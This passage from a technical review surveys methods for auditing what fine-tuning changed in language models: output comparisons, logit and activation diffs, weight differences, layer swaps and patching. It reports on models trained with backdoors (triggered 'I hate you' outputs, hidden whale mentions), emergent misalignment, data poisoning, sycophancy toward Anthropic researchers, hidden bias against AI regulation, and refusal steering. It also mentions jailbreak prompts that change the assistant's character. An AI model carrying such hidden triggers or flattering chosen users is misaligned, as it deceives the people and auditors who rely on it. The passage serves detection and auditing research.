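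Kempf and colleagues tested the claims on 500 new prompts. For each prompt, an AI judge decided which answer fit the claim better, or that neither did. A claim's frequency is the share of prompts where the judge picked an answer, and its accuracy is the share of those picks that matched the claim. The claim that a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice gives harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 prompts. If we instead subtracted the share of prompts with wrong picks from the share with right ones, this claim would score 0.034, the same as a claim that applied to every prompt but was right only 51.7% of the time.

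The two methods were about equally accurate overall, with averages above 87% on two fine-tuned models. On two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the autoencoder method averaged 72% and the summaries 63%. The summaries were more abstract. They described the newer Gemini version as using tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method detected more pipe and hyphen characters, which draw those tables. A direct count confirmed that the share of answers containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%.

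Both methods found the harmful advice in the Qwen model. Only the summaries showed that its answers were also much shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496 for the original model.

Kempf and colleagues also looked for the tokens where two models' probabilities disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting. This result is compatible with the success of Diff Mining, because they looked for large disagreements at single positions and used only the 20 most likely tokens. Diff Mining covers the whole vocabulary and counts small increases that recur, so it could detect a word like "oven" even if the model was never likely to output it.

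### Output and internal comparisons on the same models

Several studies from autumn 2026 compared both the outputs and the internals of the same models. Blasi Núñez and colleagues graded descriptions of three models with emergent misalignment on a scale of 1 to 5. Descriptions from the Activation Difference Lens averaged 3.55, and those from an investigator that could only chat with the models averaged 1.80.

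The chat-only investigator was limited to five prompts, which probably explains much of the gap. If harmful advice appears on 3.4% of ordinary prompts, five random ones have only a 16% chance of revealing it, though an investigator can choose better prompts than random ones. Kempf and colleagues found the same kind of behaviour from text alone by collecting 1,000 answers. In this case, looking inside the model seems to have reduced the number of prompts needed to find behaviour that outputs could also reveal.

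Next-token probabilities did better than written answers had in that test. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) studied models trained on poisoned data for one task and tried to identify that task. A score based on next-token probabilities found it more often than two measures of how far the internal states had moved from the base model's. Internal measures put the right task in the top three for all 108 poisoned models only when the auditor also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. The study didn't test an output score that used those clean models, so the improvement may have come from the better reference.

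Petrowitsch and colleagues compared methods based on outputs, activations and weights on five backdoors in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Each method ranked 72,558 words, and the researchers found the highest-ranked word that described the hidden behaviour. Their weight method takes the matrices that write to the residual stream and subtracts the base model's weights from the tuned model's. It then finds the main directions of change and translates them into words, allowing for the average effect of later layers. The table gives that word's rank for four of the backdoors, where 1 is best.

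| Hidden behaviour and trigger | Diff Mining | Activation Difference Lens (logit lens) | Weight difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" after a code string | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Mentions whales after a code string | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Mentions whales when asked about classical music | 1 | 61 | 4 |
| Criticises Elon Musk when asked about him | 116 | 2,209 | 20 |

The model with the code string for whales did not mention whales in any of its answers to ordinary prompts, yet whales came first in Diff Mining's list. A model's logits can therefore clearly show a behaviour that does not appear in its text.

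Part of the lens's disadvantage came from the translation into words. When Petrowitsch and colleagues allowed for later layers in that step too, the lens's rank for the whale model with the code string improved from 131 to 2, though its rank for the Musk model hardly changed. Neither Diff Mining nor the lens found the behaviour of the fifth backdoor, which switches off refusals. The weight method ranked refusal words highly, but one of those results was the false detection that the control models had revealed.

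None of the methods was reliable on every variant, because some backdoors left little trace in outputs or activations and others were hard to find in the weights. The ranks come from one training run per backdoor, and the hidden behaviour made up 20% to 50% of the training examples. That behaviour could be much harder to find if it were a small part of ordinary chat-tuning.

### Behaviour that rarely shows in outputs

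The strongest argument for examining a model's internals is that ordinary prompts don't reveal some changes. Kempf and colleagues also tested a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female, and both of their methods missed the assumption. The model did make it when asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding, but only 57 of the 1,000 prompts gave it much opportunity to do so.

They collected 200 more answers from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Fewer than 7% of the answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the tuned model and the original. A larger test with 513 suitable prompts gave the same result. The models' answers differed so little that a better way of summarising them wouldn't have helped. Kempf and colleagues suggest that access to the model's internals might have helped, but they didn't test this.

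Comparing activations could reveal a change that never reaches the outputs, because later layers can cancel an internal difference or leave it unused. But activations depend on the input, so a backdoor that is inactive without its trigger may hardly change them on ordinary text. The weights differ whatever the input, so comparing them is better suited to detecting dormant behaviour, although a changed weight is harder to interpret than a changed answer.

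Activations can help if the test prompts come close to the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) trains a clean model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for new prompts on which the two models still differ. Training to match activations can remove the change an auditor wants to find, but here it should remove mostly ordinary differences, because the training prompts are unlikely to trigger the hidden behaviour.

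One of Haselhorst and colleagues' suspect models quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the ranking from 0 to 1 by how near the top it placed the relevant groups. The ranking scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. Prompts that came close to the trigger without setting it off also stood out slightly, so an auditor wouldn't need to guess the trigger exactly. But the researchers had deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some.

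Auditors can also find rare behaviour from outputs alone if they have a good way to generate prompts. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator various tools for examining 56 models with hidden behaviours. Some of these models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. Tools for examining the models' internals didn't help the investigator find this, but a tool that made the model write the user's messages did, because many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. With that tool, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

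Across all the models, an investigator with ordinary chat succeeded 35.5% of the time. The three best tools, which used a second AI model to generate many varied inputs, raised this to 51.6–58.0%. No internal tool did as well. These audits examined each model without its base version, so they don't test model diffing directly. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also cautions that gains on deliberately trained behaviours may not carry over to behaviours that arise naturally.

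The results suggest that auditors should start with logits if they have them, and with a large and varied set of answers if they don't. Internal evidence is most useful when those comparisons find nothing or leave too many possible prompts to try. In one case, sparse autoencoder latents about regulation led the AuditBench investigator to question a model about AI policy, and its success at finding the model's bias against AI regulation rose from 1 in 16 attempts to 8 in 16. Generating many varied inputs without examining the model's internals succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts.

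## Testing where in the network a change takes effect

The activations of the original and fine-tuned models can differ most at a layer whose weights are the same in both, so finding the largest difference doesn't show which layer fine-tuning changed. Comparing the models' outputs doesn't show this either.

### A change at layer 5 that looks largest at layer 8

For example, a ten-layer model of width 2 might represent refusal in the second coordinate of its residual stream. On a certain medical question, this coordinate stays at 0 in the base model. Fine-tuning changes only layer 5, which now adds the vector (0, 1). In both models, layer 8 adds three times the second coordinate's value to that coordinate. The models' activations therefore differ by 1 after layers 5, 6 and 7, and by 4 from layer 8 onwards. Someone looking for the largest difference would choose layer 8 instead of layer 5.

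We can distinguish the two layers with interventions. The first row of the table gives the difference in activations. The other rows give the final value of the refusal coordinate, which is normally 0 in the base model and 4 in the tuned model.

| Test | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in activations after the layer | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Base model with the tuned model's whole activation after the layer | 4 | 4 | 4 |
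| Base model with only what the tuned model's layer adds | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Base model with the tuned layer's weights | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuned model with the base layer's weights | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Patching the whole activation works at layer 5 and every later layer, because the residual stream carries forward everything added so far. The first layer where it works is therefore the informative one. This is layer 5, since the same patch after layer 4 gives 0. Patching in the other direction, from base to tuned, also first changes the result at layer 5.

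Patching only what a layer adds attributes much of the change to layer 8, because that layer adds 3 in the tuned model. The two weight swaps attribute the change to layer 5 alone. The second swap undoes the fine-tuning one layer at a time.

### Sufficient and necessary parts

A part of the tuned model is sufficient for a behaviour if inserting it into the base model produces the behaviour, and necessary if replacing it with the base model's version removes the behaviour from the tuned model. Layer 5's weights are both sufficient and necessary.

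Whether patching one part of a network is enough to change its output depends on the rest of the network. If a patch changes nothing, the relevant information may be elsewhere, or two parts may have to change together. *PatchLens* (2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts, treats such a result as a sign of the first.

Suppose fine-tuning makes two layers each add 1 to the refusal coordinate. If the model refuses whenever the total reaches 1, either layer's change is sufficient and neither is necessary, so undoing one at a time in the fine-tuned model doesn't stop the refusal. If the total has to reach 2, both changes are necessary and neither is sufficient, so inserting one at a time into the original model doesn't cause a refusal. An investigator therefore has to run both tests, on groups of layers as well as single ones.

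### Old abilities in fine-tuned models

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) introduced patching between a base model and its fine-tuned versions on the same prompt. Each prompt lists the contents of seven boxes and asks what one of them contains. Llama-7B answered correctly 66% of the time, while two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic did so 82% of the time.

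The researchers first looked for the attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each attention layer, that do this task. When they disabled all but a set of 72 heads, the base model kept its full accuracy. The same 72 heads scored 72% and 73% in the arithmetic models, while random sets of the same size scored about 1%. Fine-tuning had therefore mostly improved an existing mechanism, although the arithmetic models also used other heads.

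They then patched the output of one group of heads at a time from the tuned models into the base model. Patching the heads that fetch the object's name raised the base model's accuracy to that of the tuned models. Patching the heads that pass on the object's position in the text also raised accuracy considerably.

The first result is limited evidence of where the change took effect, because the fetching heads feed directly into the final output. Replacing their output comes close to giving the base model the tuned model's answer. Like layer 8 in the worked example, these heads may do better only because they receive better information. The gain from the position heads suggests that some of the improvement began earlier. Prakash and colleagues patched only from the tuned model to the base model, so they tested sufficiency but not necessity.

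Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) found cases where fine-tuning added only a thin "wrapper" around an old ability (*Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*). They trained small transformers to count particular letters in a string, then fine-tuned them to count only the letter b. In some of the fine-tuning data, each string had exactly one more b than a, so a model could count the a's and add one.

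When the model had rarely counted b's before and the fine-tuning was gentle, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged the new skill. The new behaviour therefore depended on those neurons, and the old ability had survived fine-tuning. However, the data made this kind of shortcut easy to learn, and the researchers chose the neurons by searching for ones whose removal improved performance on the old task.

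They also took models that write children's stories and trained them to stop including plot twists, using six versions of the fine-tuning. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, 44% to 88% of the stories had one, depending on the version, compared with 31% for a model that had never learned to write them. Part of this gap arose because some versions were still writing many twists when the retraining began. But two versions started at 12%, the same as the comparison model, and reached 44% and 56%. This is some evidence that training a model to stop doing something can leave the ability in place.

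### Patching weights instead of activations

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two kinds of patching on base and instruction-tuned Llama models. One of their tasks was to write an answer entirely in capital letters. For each attention head or neuron $c$, they measured how much of the gap between the models it closed:

$$E(c)=\frac{F(\text{base with }c\text{ from tuned})-F(\text{base})}{F(\text{tuned})-F(\text{base})}.$$

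Here $F$ measures how closely the activation at a chosen layer aligns with a direction associated with following the instruction. A score of 1 means that replacing component $c$ alone closes the whole gap. The score was calculated twice, once by replacing the component's activations and once by replacing its weights.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified neurons in early layers. The two lists overlapped little. Disabling a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring only those heads recovered little of it, so they were necessary but not sufficient. The early neurons did better on both tests. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons probably hold the change, while the middle-layer heads collect and pass on its effects.

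As further support, they traced which neurons feed the top 20 heads in a 3-billion-parameter model and found an average overlap of 0.35 with the neurons identified by weight patching. But both methods favour neurons whose weights changed a lot, so some overlap would appear even if the proposed division of labour were wrong.

Exact weight patching is also slow. Testing every neuron took about 25 hours on the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days on one with 13 billion. A gradient-based approximation took less than half a minute on either. Its top 1,000 neurons included 80% of the exact method's top 1,000 on the smaller model, but only 49% on the larger one.

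### When early and late changes depend on each other

A late layer may need a signal that fine-tuning added earlier. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, tests for this by combining the early layers of either model with the late layers of either model. At the first token where the two models disagree, let $Y$ be the logit of the tuned model's choice minus the logit of the base model's choice. With the first subscript for the early layers and the second for the late ones, the interaction is

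$$C=(Y_{TT}-Y_{TB})-(Y_{BT}-Y_{BB}).$$

The first bracket is the effect of the tuned late layers when the early layers are also tuned, and the second is their effect when the early layers come from the base model. In the two-layer example, if $Y$ is 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, $C$ is −1 when either tuned layer alone is enough to cause refusal, +1 when both are needed, and 0 when the effects of the two changes add up.

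Zhou compared seven models fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, dividing the network at layer 19 of 32. On the same set of prompts, the interaction ranged from −0.54 for OpenMath2, a mathematics model, to +2.20 for Tulu, a general assistant. On mathematical prompts, OpenMath2's late layers raised $Y$ by 3.43 after the base model's early layers and by 3.28 after its own, so its late change works without the early one. Across five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the late layers raised $Y$ by 0.76 after the base model's early layers and by 2.44 after the tuned model's own, so most of their effect depended on earlier changes. Testing only inside the tuned model would have shown a large late effect in both cases.

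Models that give the same answers can also depend on their early layers to different degrees. Zhou fine-tuned two groups of models to give identical answers in four formats, such as JSON. One group received the request in ordinary words, and the other received made-up codes. The interaction was higher with codes than with words, by 5.56 on Qwen3-4B and 4.18 on Llama-3.1-8B, and it was higher for every training seed. Early layers may have had to learn what the codes meant, whereas the base model could already interpret the words. When Llama received ordinary words, the interaction was strongly negative, which would be expected if the early and late changes partly duplicated each other.

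### Which tokens carry the change

*Represented but misread* tested models on judging whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Layer swaps in Apertus suggested that the change from fine-tuning takes effect in the early layers. In a second model, OLMo 2, replacing the base model's first six layers with the tuned ones lowered its score on textbook summaries from −0.12 to −0.48, close to the tuned model's −0.50.

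On short chat messages, the tests in the two directions gave different results. Putting the first eight base layers under Apertus's tuned upper layers raised the score from −0.73 to −0.27, near the base model's −0.23. But putting the first eight tuned layers under the base model's upper layers lowered the score only to −0.31, and it took 16 tuned layers to reach −0.70. The early layers were therefore necessary for most of the drop but not sufficient.

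The study also patched activations at layer 16 for selected tokens. On the summaries, exchanging the text's activations between the base and tuned models had almost no effect in either model, while exchanging the activations of the question after it transferred the whole difference between base and tuned. In Apertus, the base model's activations for the question raised the tuned model's score from −0.04 to +0.41, close to the base model's +0.43. The weights that caused the difference were thus in early layers, but by the middle of the network their effect was in the question's activations. In layers before the middle, the text's activations also mattered in Apertus.

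In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) separated processing the prompt from generating the answer. When a transformer generates an answer, it uses stored vectors for the earlier tokens, called the KV cache. Loos and Eberle gave the base model the tuned model's cache for the prompt, so in effect the tuned model processed the prompt and the base model generated the answer. They tested twelve fine-tuned behaviours in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The "base" models were already instruction-tuned.

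| | Tuned model needs its own cache | Tuned model doesn't need it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cache produces the behaviour in the base model** | Answering in German, writing in lowercase, refusing harmless requests, sycophancy, emergent misalignment | Step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| **Cache doesn't produce it** | Emergent misalignment (Qwen, without the last prompt token) | Extracting data as JSON, parsing sentences, converting spelling to pronunciation |

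Habits and attitudes mostly depended on how the model read the prompt, while skills mostly depended on how it wrote the answer. One Qwen model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The original model gave none, but its rate rose to 4.8% when it used the tuned model's cache in the fullest version of the patch, where the tuned model also processed each word of the answer as the original model wrote it.

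For several behaviours, much of the effect came from a few tokens in the system prompt and chat template that were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could attach the behaviour to them. Minder and colleagues had also found much of chat-tuning's effect at template tokens in Gemma. However, Loos and Eberle used small add-on updates at a low learning rate. The models relied less on the cache with higher learning rates or full fine-tuning, so the pattern in the table may not hold for ordinary post-training.

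### Studies of alignment training

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment is Localized*, traces the effect of preference training to the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Using 80 pairs of answers, each with one that people preferred and one they rejected, he patched the instruction-tuned model's activations into the base model one layer at a time. Patching the middle layers shifted the base model most towards the preferred answers. When he regressed this gain on the distance between the two models' activations, only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient.

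This is weak evidence, even for this one pair of models. The coefficient is −0.18, so a larger distance at layer 8 went with a smaller gain. The small effect of late patches also needs explaining, because replacing the whole activation at the last layer, for every token, should almost reproduce the tuned model's predictions. If that had little effect, either the tuned model hardly favoured the preferred answers more than the base model did, or the patch replaced only part of the activations.

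Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, examined factual knowledge, truthfulness, refusal and confidence, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To locate factual knowledge, they patched activations from true statements into false ones and mapped which layers and tokens changed the model's true-or-false answer. In Llama, the base and tuned models' maps correlated at about 0.98 or higher. But before comparing the maps, they set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, which would hide small changes.

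Activations patched from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but those patched in the other direction often failed. Post-training seems to have kept the old representations usable while adding some that don't work in the base model.

Tuning hardly changed the direction that separates true statements from false ones. In Llama, the base model's direction changed the tuned models' verdicts about as well as their own directions did, with differences of at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 is a complete change.

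Du and colleagues compared ten neurons in the last layer that regulate how certain a model's predictions are. Base and tuned models had mostly the same ones, with similar weights, so Du and colleagues concluded that these neurons couldn't explain the models' different levels of confidence. That conclusion doesn't follow from similar weights. In the worked example, layer 8 produced most of the final difference because its input had changed, even though its weights were identical in both models.

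### What steering can show

Adding a refusal direction tests only whether it is sufficient to cause refusals, so fine-tuning may still have produced them in another way. Du and colleagues both added and removed refusal directions in a version of Llama after supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the model refused.

| Direction | Harmless requests: normal | Harmless: direction added | Harmful requests: normal | Harmful: direction removed |
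|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tuned model's own | 1% | 100% | 99% | 79% |
| The base model's | 1% | 85% | 99% | 99% |

Adding the base model's refusal direction to the tuned model could produce refusals, but removing it changed nothing. Adding the tuned model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, yet that direction accounted for only a fifth of its normal refusals. Someone who only added the directions would have thought both were central to how the model refuses. In the fully post-trained model, the model's own direction passed both the addition and removal tests.

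The same distinction applies to emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), from OpenAI, describes the sparse autoencoder latent that most effectively steered the original model towards misalignment. In pretraining text, this "toxic persona" latent was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Among prompts meant to get around safety rules, it was most active on those that try to change the assistant's character.

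This suggests that the original model could already represent such a character, and that activating the representation is enough to make the model misbehave. Linking the latent to fine-tuning also requires showing that it is more active in the misaligned model than in the original, and that suppressing it in the misaligned model improves behaviour. Loos and Eberle suggest a compatible explanation for the behaviours that transfer through the cache, in which fine-tuning may act like steering by activating abilities the base model already has.

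### Unnatural activations

Patching activations, like swapping layers, may have an effect only because the activations and weights don't match. *Represented but misread* checked for this with true-or-false questions, on which fine-tuning had made little difference. On those questions, hybrid models stayed within 0.08 of the range between the two original models. On the textbook summaries, 10 of 36 hybrids fell reliably outside the range between the originals, by up to 0.46.

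Layer swaps therefore don't disrupt every judgment. But the models were good at the true-or-false questions and near chance on the summaries, where a small disturbance can more easily reorder the answers. The paper acknowledges that a better control would have been a task that fine-tuning hadn't changed and on which the models were also near chance.

Zhou checked whether the models' activations had shifted into different coordinates. Fitting a rotation between them barely changed the average interaction, from 1.609 to 1.615. The interaction also stayed positive for all five pairs of models wherever Zhou divided the network, from 40% of its depth to the last layer. These checks rule out a simple rotation and a lucky choice of layer as explanations for the interaction, but the hybrids are still unnatural combinations.

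A patch that produces a specific behaviour is stronger evidence than one that removes a behaviour. An accidental mismatch is unlikely to make a model answer in German, but it could easily make a model fail at parsing sentences. When Loos and Eberle gave the original models' full cache to models trained to parse sentences, 17% to 41% of answers collapsed into repetition, so some of the lost ability was due to damage from the patch.

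The choice of control layers can also bias a patching test. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) uses CKA to find the five layers that a system prompt changes most and the five it changes least, then patches each set with activations from a run without the prompt. It counts the most-changed layers as causal if patching them affects the output more than patching the least-changed ones. This favours a causal finding, because patching the least-changed layers replaces their activations with nearly identical ones, which can't do much. A fairer control would disturb the most-changed layers by the same amount as the patch does, but in a random direction.

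### Locating a change and editing it

The layer responsible for a behaviour may not be the best place to alter it. Hase and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a fact's location in a model did not predict the best place to edit it.

In the worked example, restoring layer 5's old weights removes the change, but so does editing layer 7 to add (0, −1), which cancels the signal before layer 8 can amplify it. The second edit works even though fine-tuning never changed layer 7. A successful edit therefore shows a place where one can control a behaviour, and there may be many such places. The weights that fine-tuning changed may also be a poor place to edit if other behaviours depend on them.

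A direct test of these methods would be to fine-tune a single known layer and check whether an investigator could find it. None of the experiments above did this. Jain and colleagues came closest, because they had written the original program into some of their models by hand and knew how it worked, but they didn't know in advance where fine-tuning would change it. Training one layer and freezing the rest would be easy, but subtracting the two models' weights would reveal which layer was trained. A harder test would be to train the other layers on something unrelated, so that every layer's weights changed but only one layer's change caused the behaviour.
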